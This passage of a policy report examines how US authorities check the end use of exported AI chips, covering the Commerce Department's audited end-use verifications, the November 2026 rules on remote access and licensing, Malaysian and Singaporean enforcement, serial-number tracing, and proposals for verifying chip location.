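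State is meanwhile reducing the number of sales that need close review. ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews* reports that State plans a general licence for certain shipments to trusted governments, a shorter munitions list and a presumption of approval for error-free qualifying applications. State decided about 25,000 arms licences in fiscal 2026, and officials hope the changes will let enforcement staff concentrate on the riskiest cases. If that happens, the unfavourable rate could rise without arms exports becoming less safe, because the checks would cover a riskier set of buyers.

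## The Commerce Department's end-use checks and their gaps

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks exported AI chips and other dual-use goods. Its staff completed 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, according to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress*, more than four times as many as the State Department began under Blue Lantern. BIS does not publish how many involved AI chips. Two 2026 audits found that its staff often failed to follow up on checks that had gone badly.

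### From shipping record to rating

A BIS check always includes a visit, whereas embassy staff can complete a Blue Lantern check by letter. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General describes the procedure in its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026).

If an American company sells 100 AI servers to a cloud provider in Malaysia, an end-use check happens only if an export compliance specialist at BIS picks that sale out of millions of shipping records. BIS's annual targeting strategy gives priority to high-risk goods, emerging technologies and regions of concern. Specialists search shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for sales that fit the strategy, including sales that needed no licence, and submit their choices for approval.

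The specialist then asks the exporter for documents such as the airway bill, the invoice and a description of the product, and notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An export control officer, a BIS official based at a US embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. The officer looks for the servers at their final destination, collects evidence and writes a trip report that recommends one of three ratings. A supervisor makes the final decision.

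| Rating | What the officer found | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods as the licence and US rules allow | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | Signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | Open an investigative lead and add the parties to the watch list |
| Unverified | The officer could not finish the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the goods | Add the parties to the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List |

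An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry that can become a criminal or administrative case. The watch list is internal and flags a company for closer screening when its name appears on a licence application. The Unverified List is public. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for a company on it, and need a signed statement from the company before sending it goods that require no licence.

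The difference between the two lists matters for AI chips because most sales to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence until November 2026, so there was no application to check against the watch list. The Unverified List did apply to those sales, but BIS guidance lets staff decide whether an unverified result justifies a nomination.

BIS's results are also hard to compare with the State Department's, because BIS rates unverified cases separately and State counts them as unfavourable.

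### Who makes the checks

BIS made 1,033 checks in 2013 and 1,509 in 2023, an increase of 46%, according to GAO. Positions in the bureau's enforcement branch grew by 44% between 2013 and 2024, so BIS probably made more checks because it had more people, not because it had found a faster method. In fiscal 2024 it completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries. The next year it completed 1,840 checks, an increase of up to 28%, in 73 countries.

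Few of those extra people went abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists ten posts with 12 officers in total. Four posts are in East and Southeast Asia (Singapore, Taipei, Beijing and Hong Kong), and the others are in India, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Germany, Finland and Canada. A U.S. House bill, the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), puts the number at 11. The twelfth person is probably an export control analyst, whom BIS counted separately in its reply to the auditors.

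Officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, or between 135 and 147 each. That is nearly three a week, on top of their work with foreign governments and companies. Since the number of officers had barely changed, each probably made more checks than the year before. Their methods may have improved, or they may have spent less time on each visit. The year's ratings might help to distinguish between these explanations, but BIS has not published them.

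Where BIS has no officer, it can send two special agents from the United States on what it calls Sentinel trips. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said in September 2024 that BIS had nobody in South America and sometimes flew agents there, including to Brazil, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Brazil is one of five countries BIS now regards as having a higher than normal risk of chip diversion, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

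In 2025, 12 officers were spread across ten cities, so the post in Singapore, the only one in Southeast Asia, can have had no more than three and probably had one or two. At the average pace, two officers would make fewer than 300 checks a year. Those checks would have to cover all kinds of dual-use goods, from machine tools to laboratory equipment, in every country the post is responsible for.

BIS's priorities also shift with events. In fiscal 2023, 502 of its checks, about a third, mainly concerned the risk of goods reaching Russia or Belarus. It approved 238 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, though some of these may be among the 502, because Hong Kong is a route to Russia. The remaining checks had to cover AI chips along with all other goods.

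Only 54 of the 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025 came before a licence decision. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 565 applications. It usually inspects a buyer only after the goods have arrived, when it is too late to stop that delivery, though a bad result can still block later ones.

### How specialists chose cases and kept records

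For the May audit, the Inspector General's staff reviewed 157 of the 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus: all 38 unfavourable checks, all 94 unverified ones and 25 of the 544 favourable ones. They also interviewed the eight specialists who had selected the checks. Because most of the sample consists of unfavourable or unverified checks, its percentages don't apply to BIS's checks in general.

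Most of the specialists did not say whether they used the bureau's targeting strategy, and one was not familiar with it. One searched for transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None had made a risk assessment for their region or kept a record of how they chose their cases, so no one could check whether a suspicious sale was missed because it looked harmless or because nobody had searched for it.

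The searches were mostly manual, in spreadsheets with millions of rows. New specialists without the right security clearance could not search some of the systems and worked from extracts that colleagues gave them. Staff often learned of rule changes by email, as they did with the October 2022 controls on AI chips.

The specialists had not put the supporting documents for 111 of the 157 checks into BIS's case-management system. They later produced documents for 79 of these. They could find nothing for seven, not even the officer's trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers.

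Missing evidence would be especially harmful in a check on AI servers. A trip report may record that an officer saw 100 servers, but a supervisor needs the serial numbers to confirm that they were the 100 the exporter shipped.

### What happened after a bad result

The auditors then examined whether BIS had followed up on bad results. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had no investigative lead. Fifteen of the 94 unverified checks had produced no watch-list entry, and 23 had produced one only after more than a year. The longest delay was 706 days. BIS told the auditors that an entry should take days, and blamed the workload at the height of the sanctions on Russia. Staff added 19 of the missing names only after the auditors had asked about them.

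BIS used the Unverified List even less. None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 in fiscal 2023 did. For another 19, specialists said they should have nominated the parties. In one case, a company had not answered a request to complete the check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be. The officer recommended a listing, but no one made the nomination, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

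This kind of failure would help a chip smuggler most. Supermicro's customer allegedly kept buying for about two years, so a buyer that failed a check at the start of a similar scheme could have finished it before a 706-day delay ended. Because the Hong Kong company never appeared on the public list, other exporters had no way to learn from BIS's failed visit.

Even when BIS opens a case, the investigation generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus during the period the auditors reviewed, and only seven had closed.

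#### BIS's reply

BIS accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations, including those for written procedures, training and controls to ensure supervisors confirm the follow-up. It refused to study the cost of replacing its manual searches, saying it was already working on automated tools as money became available. The auditors counted that recommendation as done.

The auditors also wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying that the right number depends on changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that a target would encourage them to rush. The auditors did not accept this refusal and replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. A target for the number of checks could reward quick visits to easy sites, but an estimate of how many buyers present a serious risk would not.

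BIS also objected to the auditors' statement that it checks less than 1% of exported items. It said that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or harmless. The objection is fair, because the useful figure would be the share of *controlled* goods that officers check, which the auditors did not calculate.

BIS's claim that its checks were effective is less convincing. BIS noted that almost 20% of the Russia-related checks were "non-favorable", which the Inspector General changed to "unfavorable" when summing up the reply. Only 6% were unfavourable. The other 14% were unverified, meaning that BIS could not finish the check. An unverified result is useful if it leads to restrictions on the buyer, but often it did not.

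The Inspector General had reported similar problems in 2020, when specialists also chose cases in different ways and some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the guides it produced only explained how to enter data into the case system. Its latest promise to write procedures therefore deserves some scepticism until the auditors have seen the results.

### The backlog in China and Hong Kong

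The second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), came out in June. It covers the 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong that BIS approved in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. The auditors checked whether BIS had made the visits, closed the files on time and acted on the results.

| Fiscal year | US exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | One verification per |
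|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |

The auditors describe this as "less than 1 percent", but the share over the five years was about 0.007%. As with the Russia figures, the total includes much harmless trade.

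Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the case system after months or years. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, for goods worth $1.75 million in total. At BIS's request, the auditors redacted the descriptions of the goods from the public version, so readers can't tell whether any were AI chips. Two of the verifications concerned goods worth an average of $332,000 each, about the price of an eight-GPU server, but also of much laboratory and factory equipment.

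BIS had visited the buyers in most of the other 76 cases, but specialists had not submitted the results to a supervisor for a final rating. They had ten days to submit favourable results and five to submit unfavourable ones. Half the files had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. Because of these delays, staff had opened no investigative lead in five cases and had left 13 parties with unfavourable results off the watch list.

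The auditors blamed this on weak supervision. The case system can't send reminders about overdue checks, so supervisors have to open each file to find them. BIS's managers learned of the overdue and missing checks from the auditors, then flagged the buyers BIS had never visited for extra scrutiny and opened leads or made watch-list entries for the 13 parties.

BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to monitor open checks routinely and to send regular reports to the head of enforcement. It disagreed with the finding that it "has not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" for China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement, and blamed weaknesses on the previous administration. The first argument is reasonable, since the auditors did not examine BIS's criminal investigations or fines, but it does not explain why the 23 visits never took place.

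### What a site visit cannot settle

Better procedures would fix much of what the auditors found. Other limits would remain even if BIS handled every file perfectly.

#### Permission and notice

American officials have no right to enter a building in another country, so a visit depends on the consent of the host government and the company. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it could start moving the company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. This threat may partly explain why checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 to 238 the following year, though China also lifted its pandemic border restrictions in January 2023.

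Malaysia and Singapore are easier places to work, and BIS lists both governments as partners. But a partner government can still be slow, or can choose to handle a sensitive company itself. BIS cited officers' uncertain access as one reason it could not commit to a set number of checks.

BIS notifies governments or companies before a check, which gives a dishonest buyer time to borrow servers from another site or set out replicas, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Checking serial numbers makes this harder, because a buyer who has sent a particular machine to Shenzhen can't get it back in two days. The officer should therefore bring the supplier's list of serial numbers and choose which machines to switch on. The auditors found that the shipping papers an officer would need for this were optional and often missing from the central file.

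#### One visit, one moment

As with Blue Lantern, a favourable rating covers only the day of the visit. In September 2024 a BIS official saw boxed Nvidia equipment at Megaspeed's data centre, which neither proved diversion nor showed normal use. BIS has not said what rating it gave that check, or whether anyone went back.

Repeat visits to the main sites would not take many people. In Malaysia, 55 of the approved data-centre projects have begun operating. Visiting each one every three months would take 220 checks a year, about as many as one and a half officers now make. The Singapore post would still have to check the other countries it covers, so BIS would have to send it more staff.

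#### Who uses the chips

An officer at a colocation site can count the machines and match their serial numbers, but the landlord may be unable to tell the officer whether the tenant rents the machines' computing power to a Chinese company. Such remote use was generally lawful until November 2026, so a BIS officer who discovered it would often have had no violation to report.

The new rule on remote access gives suppliers a reason to ask data centres about their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This could give officers a customer list to compare with what they see. Verifying the list would take contracts, payment records and network logs, which a visitor can't check by walking through a server hall.

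#### Sales that needed no licence

Before the November 2026 rule, the country-based licence requirement for advanced GPUs covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand fell outside it. Without a licence application, BIS could not make a pre-licence check, attach licence conditions or ask for a list of end users as part of its review.

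Post-shipment verifications were possible for these sales, but only if a specialist noticed the sales. This is harder with AI servers than with most American goods, because a server built in Taiwan and sent straight to Malaysia never passes through the United States and so has no American export declaration. US controls still apply to it, but BIS would have to learn about the sale from the supplier, a tip, intelligence or commercial trade data.

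Specialists have usually searched American export records for single suspicious shipments. When trade surges, they could instead start with the few companies responsible for most of the increase. Megaspeed and Supermicro's customer each bought billions of dollars' worth of AI hardware, so a short list would probably have included both.

### Plans for more staff and money

BIS says it lacks the people to do more. David Peters, its head of enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that illegal uses of American technology "plainly outpace our current resources". In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), he promised to prioritize more staff, better data analysis, training and work with other countries.

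Peters also argued that enforcement pays for itself. His branch received $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures. But about half of the penalties came from one chip-design software company, Cadence. The figures don't show that more end-use checks would bring in more money, and preventing diversion is a better reason for doing them.

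For fiscal 2026 the administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS, including money for 18 more officers abroad. Congress provided $235 million, 23% more than the year before. In July 2026 Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the bureau, proposed in *FY27 BIS Budget* to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65. The whole bureau would receive $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*.

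Kessler's figure of 25 officials is hard to reconcile with the 11 officers members of Congress were still counting in April. It may include funded positions that BIS had not yet filled, or other kinds of staff. If most of the 25 were vacancies, the number of visits won't rise until BIS has hired, trained and posted the new officers.

The Export Controls Enforcement Act would set a legal minimum number of officers. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced it in July 2025 with a minimum of 20 officers for five years. The version that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026 requires at least 30, according to her office's *Kamlager-Dove, Huizenga, Meeks, Shreve Celebrate Committee Passage of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The vote was 41 to 3. It is the latest step listed on the *Export Controls Enforcement Act* page of the bill tracker Legilist. The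 bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

At today's pace, 30 officers would make more than 4,000 checks a year. But many of the failures that the two audits found happened before or after the visits, in the work of the specialists who choose the cases and handle the results. If BIS nearly tripled the number of officers and kept the same specialists and software, the backlog would probably grow. The 2027 request does include 57 new staff for leads and prosecutions and 290 more enforcement agents. BIS also plans to replace its case system, though it has not said when.

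GAO has asked for a plan that would determine how many people each of these jobs needs. In June 2025 it reported that BIS had last made a long-term assessment of its workload in 2016, and had stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials blamed unpredictable funding. The bureau gave GAO a newer assessment, from March 2024, but not the model behind its numbers. Commerce agreed to produce a long-term workforce plan. Kessler's testimony shows that one is still needed, because he said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" but asked for a little over twice as many positions.

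Peters also wants Congress to raise fines. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the dual-use export rules is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. In one of the smuggling cases on Epoch AI's list, servers worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price resold for $230 million. The markup was $50 million, and a fine of twice the manufacturer's price would be $360 million. Counting only money, the smuggler would come out ahead on average unless the chance of a fine was more than about one in seven. Prison sentences and seizures add to the risk, but a shell company may never pay its fine. If officers can visit only a few buyers, higher fines would have to make up for the low chance of being caught.

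A law of August 2025 also requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on licence applications involving companies on the Entity List or a related list of military end users, with the date, place and result of any end-use checks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that everything except the aggregate statistics will normally stay confidential. The law covers only companies in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Singapore is not one of them, so BIS would not have to include its checks on Megaspeed.

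## Licences, disclosure duties and chip tracking

BIS officers can visit only the buyers they know about. To follow up a surge, an investigator has to find out where each shipment was going, where the chips are now and who uses them. Licences and export permits record the declared destination. Serial numbers and electronic location checks can help establish where a chip is, and the newest American rules require sellers to ask who will use it.

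### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to resell these servers to another company in Malaysia. As an interim final rule, it is already binding, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

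BIS decides the applications case by case. According to an article in the National Law Review (2026), officials consider American security, how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS. Applications for Malaysia therefore face a harder test than those for Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia also needs licences, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports a presumption of approval for its group of countries.

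Sellers need no licence under this part of the rule if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Instead, they must report each month's transactions to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The exception matters in practice because Oracle and other American companies are expanding in Malaysia. A front company with an American address could try to claim it, but officials would at least learn the company's name from the report.

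A licence application tells BIS the declared destination before the chips leave, so it can check the buyer first. Under the new rule, Supermicro would have had to apply for a licence to supply the customer that allegedly lacked the power to run its servers, and an official could have looked into the site before any servers shipped.

The rule should also give BIS a count of the chips lawfully sent to each of the five countries, which trade analysts have never had. Suppose Malaysian customs data implied imports of 80,000 accelerators in a month while BIS's licences and reports covered 50,000. Either the price per chip assumed in the estimate was wrong or someone was selling without a licence. Outsiders will probably not be able to make this comparison, since BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential.

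### Why rented chips leave no trace in trade data

A chip's destination does not show who uses it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a customer with remote access typically rents computing capacity without receiving any hardware, software or technology, so customs officers have nothing to record.

Rent paid for AI chips in another country counts as trade in services. Statistical offices publish this trade under broad headings such as computer services, and the figures do not show which chips a customer used or how many.

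ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it puts the share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk calls the numbers illustrative, and its April estimate for the whole supply was higher, at more than a third. If the 1.2 million figure is roughly right, rented chips give Chinese companies more capacity than all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

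ChinaTalk also counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of capacity added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. If supplied by Blackwell racks, that capacity would need at least 600 MW, including cooling. Electricity use by Malaysian data centres rose by about 800 MW between 2025 and August 2026, based on the lower of two estimates for August. Chinese tenants could therefore account for most of that growth, and much of the region's import boom could be explained without smuggling.

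The business of renting computing capacity to Chinese companies grew because American companies could not sell them the best chips, but renting appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres went up in countries near China to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

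### The limit on computing for Chinese companies

The November rule restricts this trade by controlling the supply of hardware. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the operator gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Unlike the licence requirement for the five countries, this one has no exception for operators based in the United States.

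TPP is BIS's measure of a chip's computing speed. It starts from the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second. In one such operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is the basic step in multiplying the large tables that AI models consist of. BIS counts it as two operations and multiplies by the length of the numbers in bits:

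*TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length*

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre passes the limit with its 758th H100. The National Law Review article makes the same calculation for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
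|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low compared with the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26.9 million units of TPP a year without a licence. Running 758 H100s takes about 1.3 MW with cooling, and five racks of B200s take less than 0.8 MW. Satellites cannot reliably identify data centres that small, and national electricity figures would not reveal them either. BIS can enforce the limit only if someone tells it who the customers are.

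Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres" that share work. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), it is unclear whether the capacity rented by separate Chinese customers has to be added together. If not, ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same operator without a licence. This may not matter much for a limit meant to stop companies from training advanced models, provided the ten are really unrelated.

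The control also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre in Johor buys servers for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the servers have not moved. Operators that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, and BIS has not defined "significant volume".

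### What sellers must record

The monthly reports on American-owned recipients in the five countries must name the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users. They must also give the product, its export-control classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Analysts have had to guess the number and type of chips from customs values, but these reports include both. The National Law Review's list of the reports' contents does not include serial numbers, so an officer could not use a report alone to match a machine in a server hall to a particular sale.

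For any data centre abroad, BIS expects a seller to obtain and keep records of how the operator checks its own customers. Those records must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the operator does not provide enough information, the seller must resolve any doubts before shipping. The seller must also warn the buyer that later renting to restricted companies may need a licence.

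The checks also cover the data centre's own customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it has reason to know that a data centre's customer, though not itself Chinese, is using the capacity to train or provide models for a Chinese company. A seller in Taiwan may therefore have to ask an operator in Johor about a software company in Singapore and that company's clients in Shenzhen, even though the businesses answering would lose money by reporting a problem.

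### How far the customer checks close the gap

The checks supply the missing information about users, at least on paper, and they should work best on large operators. According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at data centres linked to Chinese tenants. An official could examine the contracts for all three in a few weeks. Large operators also depend on banks and on further deliveries from Nvidia, so they have much to lose by giving a false answer.

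Some customers and lenders have already changed their plans or are reconsidering them. In early November, before BIS published the rule, Oracle reportedly cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials expressed concern. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that bankers are reconsidering a loan for Nvidia chips that the Singapore company Aolani Cloud planned to buy to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

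The same story reports that Chinese companies are exploring access through local firms in the United States and Europe without obvious ties to China. If the real owner holds its stake through relatives or nominees, a seller that asks about ownership may get an answer that looks complete but omits the real owner. Sellers have no power to demand bank records, and BIS has only about a dozen officers abroad to check the answers. The rule does not cover renting chips installed in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this.

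There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows to each user. The operator may use the capacity only for this purpose, and the seller has to report the arrangement to BIS. At DayOne, which runs the two largest of the three Johor sites, 69% of revenue comes from a technology company with a short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, the company is probably ByteDance. The same accelerators can also train language models. Counting the servers would not reveal such a switch, so an inspector would need the operator's records of what they ran.

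#### Disputes over the law

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to control cloud computing, but Congress has not passed the bill. The licence requirement for the five countries would be more likely to survive a court challenge than the control on renting, because it concerns the shipment of goods.

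BIS also says some of this renting was already illegal. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence for chips "for an entity" based in China. BIS now interprets those words to include a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity remotely, and it advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. The National Law Review calls this retroactive, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about earlier deals as contestable. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia had set almost the same threshold, telling data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

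The dispute affects how to interpret the 2025 surge. If BIS is right, some of the chips that stayed in Malaysia were there in breach of American law, even though they were at known sites with the power switched on. Comparing imports with power capacity could not have revealed this.

### Malaysia's permits and seizures

An American licence covers the shipment of AI chips to Malaysia. Malaysia introduced its own permit rule on 14 July 2025 to control onward shipments. Companies need a permit to export AI chips of American origin from Malaysia, ship them through the country or transfer them between carriers there. Permit applications include the chips' next destination, which American export records do not contain.

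The rule is based on the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's law on sensitive exports. The trade ministry announced it under a general clause that requires 30 days' notice for goods not on the official control list, and said it was still considering whether to add AI chips to that list. This may be why The Rakyat Post reported in November 2026 that the government admitted to having no specific law against re-exporting chips. The admission is otherwise hard to reconcile with the customs service's seizures of servers for lack of a permit.

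Customs officials have announced two seizures under the rule, both at Kuala Lumpur's airport. On 5 June 2026 they found 72 servers, worth about $13 million according to The Straits Times, and that October they found 30, worth $12.2 million according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

These seizures show that Malaysian officers are willing to inspect cargo, but they have caught little. If each server held eight accelerators, the two shipments contained 816. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, or about 770 a day, so the officers stopped about one day's worth of smuggling by all routes. The senders had not applied for permits, so the permit system did not directly expose either shipment. But the permit requirement made the shipments illegal under Malaysian law, so customs could seize them without enforcing American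 law.

After the US rule took effect, Malaysia told data-centre operators to follow it if they use chips made with 5-nanometre or finer technology, according to The Rakyat Post. Nvidia's A100, which the United States has restricted since 2022, is a 7-nanometre chip, so the instruction doesn't seem to cover it. Under Malaysia's planned disclosure law, the government would also learn each data centre's operator, location and number of chips.

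Under the November US rule, host countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing under US export controls. This may make officials in Malaysia more willing to inspect cargo, but it could also make them less willing to publicise what they find.

### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

Singapore prosecutes buyers who lie to suppliers about who will use a server, as in the Aperia case, instead of enforcing American export controls. The offence, fraud by false representation, carries up to 20 years in prison.

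Under this approach, prosecutors have to prove that the buyer knowingly gave the supplier false information. They do not have to prove that the chips reached China, which is usually the hardest part of an export-control case because the evidence is in a country that will not help. An email that names the real customer may be enough, even if investigators never find the servers.

Fraud charges also don't work if the supplier knows the real customer, because nobody has deceived the supplier. A company that buys servers honestly and later decides to sell them to China may not have committed fraud either, unless it had promised not to. The new American licensing rule may let Singapore prosecute more cases, because suppliers now have to ask buyers for more written statements, and each false statement can be evidence.

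### Serial numbers and the rack in Shanghai

A server's serial number can connect it to the original sale if it turns up in the wrong country. This happened with a Gigabyte rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in Shanghai. On 30 November 2026, three days after Bloomberg reported the discovery, Gigabyte announced that it had traced the rack to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

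The trace showed the rack's first destination and, with the Chinese loan filing, a later location, but not who moved it between them. Gigabyte said that it did not know how the machine had reached Shanghai, and it has not named the customer. It believes that it later sent the same customer more equipment in small quantities. It said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it, so the trace depended on the manufacturer choosing to look up its own records after journalists had published the discovery.

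The rack reached China despite the resale ban in Gigabyte's agreement. Gigabyte has also told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies, but violations would be even harder to detect because no machine has to move.

Chinese loan records may contain more serial numbers. The Reuters story in The Straits Times mentions Chinese central bank records of up to $270 million worth of AI computing equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, used to raise money. Lenders list serial numbers so that they can claim the right machine if the borrower does not pay, which makes smuggled hardware easier to find when its owner borrows against it. At $34,000 per chip, $270 million worth of restricted AI servers would contain about 8,000 chips, but the records may include ordinary machines or inflated values.

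Serial numbers would be more useful if one office held them all. A chip designer, a server maker and several distributors may each have part of the record for a single machine, so an officer who finds a suspicious server has to ask each of them. A central register, like those in the treaty proposals, would reduce this to one search, but someone would still have to see the server first. A smuggler can also remove the label, though the number stored in the GPU itself is harder to change.

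### Checking a chip's location by its reply time

Location verification would provide evidence of where a chip is without relying on a journalist or an inspector to find it. It works because no signal can travel faster than light. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a message sent over fibre comes back within a millisecond, it has travelled no more than about 100 kilometres each way.

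Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to an accelerator that is supposed to be in Johor. The accelerator signs the number with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The test can therefore rule out China, although it can't distinguish Johor from Kuala Lumpur.

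A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the trusted server, while a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away. A chip that really is in Johor could take 40 milliseconds to reply because of congestion or an indirect cable route. The server can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, which reduces the effect of temporary congestion. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also matters, because each unexplained millisecond adds 100 kilometres to its possible distance from the server.

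The method would fail if a smuggler copied a chip's secret key, because a computer in Johor could then respond in place of the chip in Shanghai. The security of the key therefore matters more than the precision of the clock. The smuggler would have to extract a separate key from every missing chip.

This test would have made the Supermicro deception harder, because a replica server has no accelerator to sign the number. But working servers still in boxes would not respond either, so a lack of response would justify asking when a hall is due to open and checking again after that date.

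#### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill as introduced would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. Sellers would also have had to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its authorised location or that someone had tampered with it. Any version that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

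Nvidia has developed software that can help track chips. In December 2025 it announced a monitoring service that customers could choose to install on their own machines, which it said would show them where their GPUs were. The location feature was to work on Blackwell chips first and to rely partly on how long messages take to travel between a customer's chips and Nvidia's servers.

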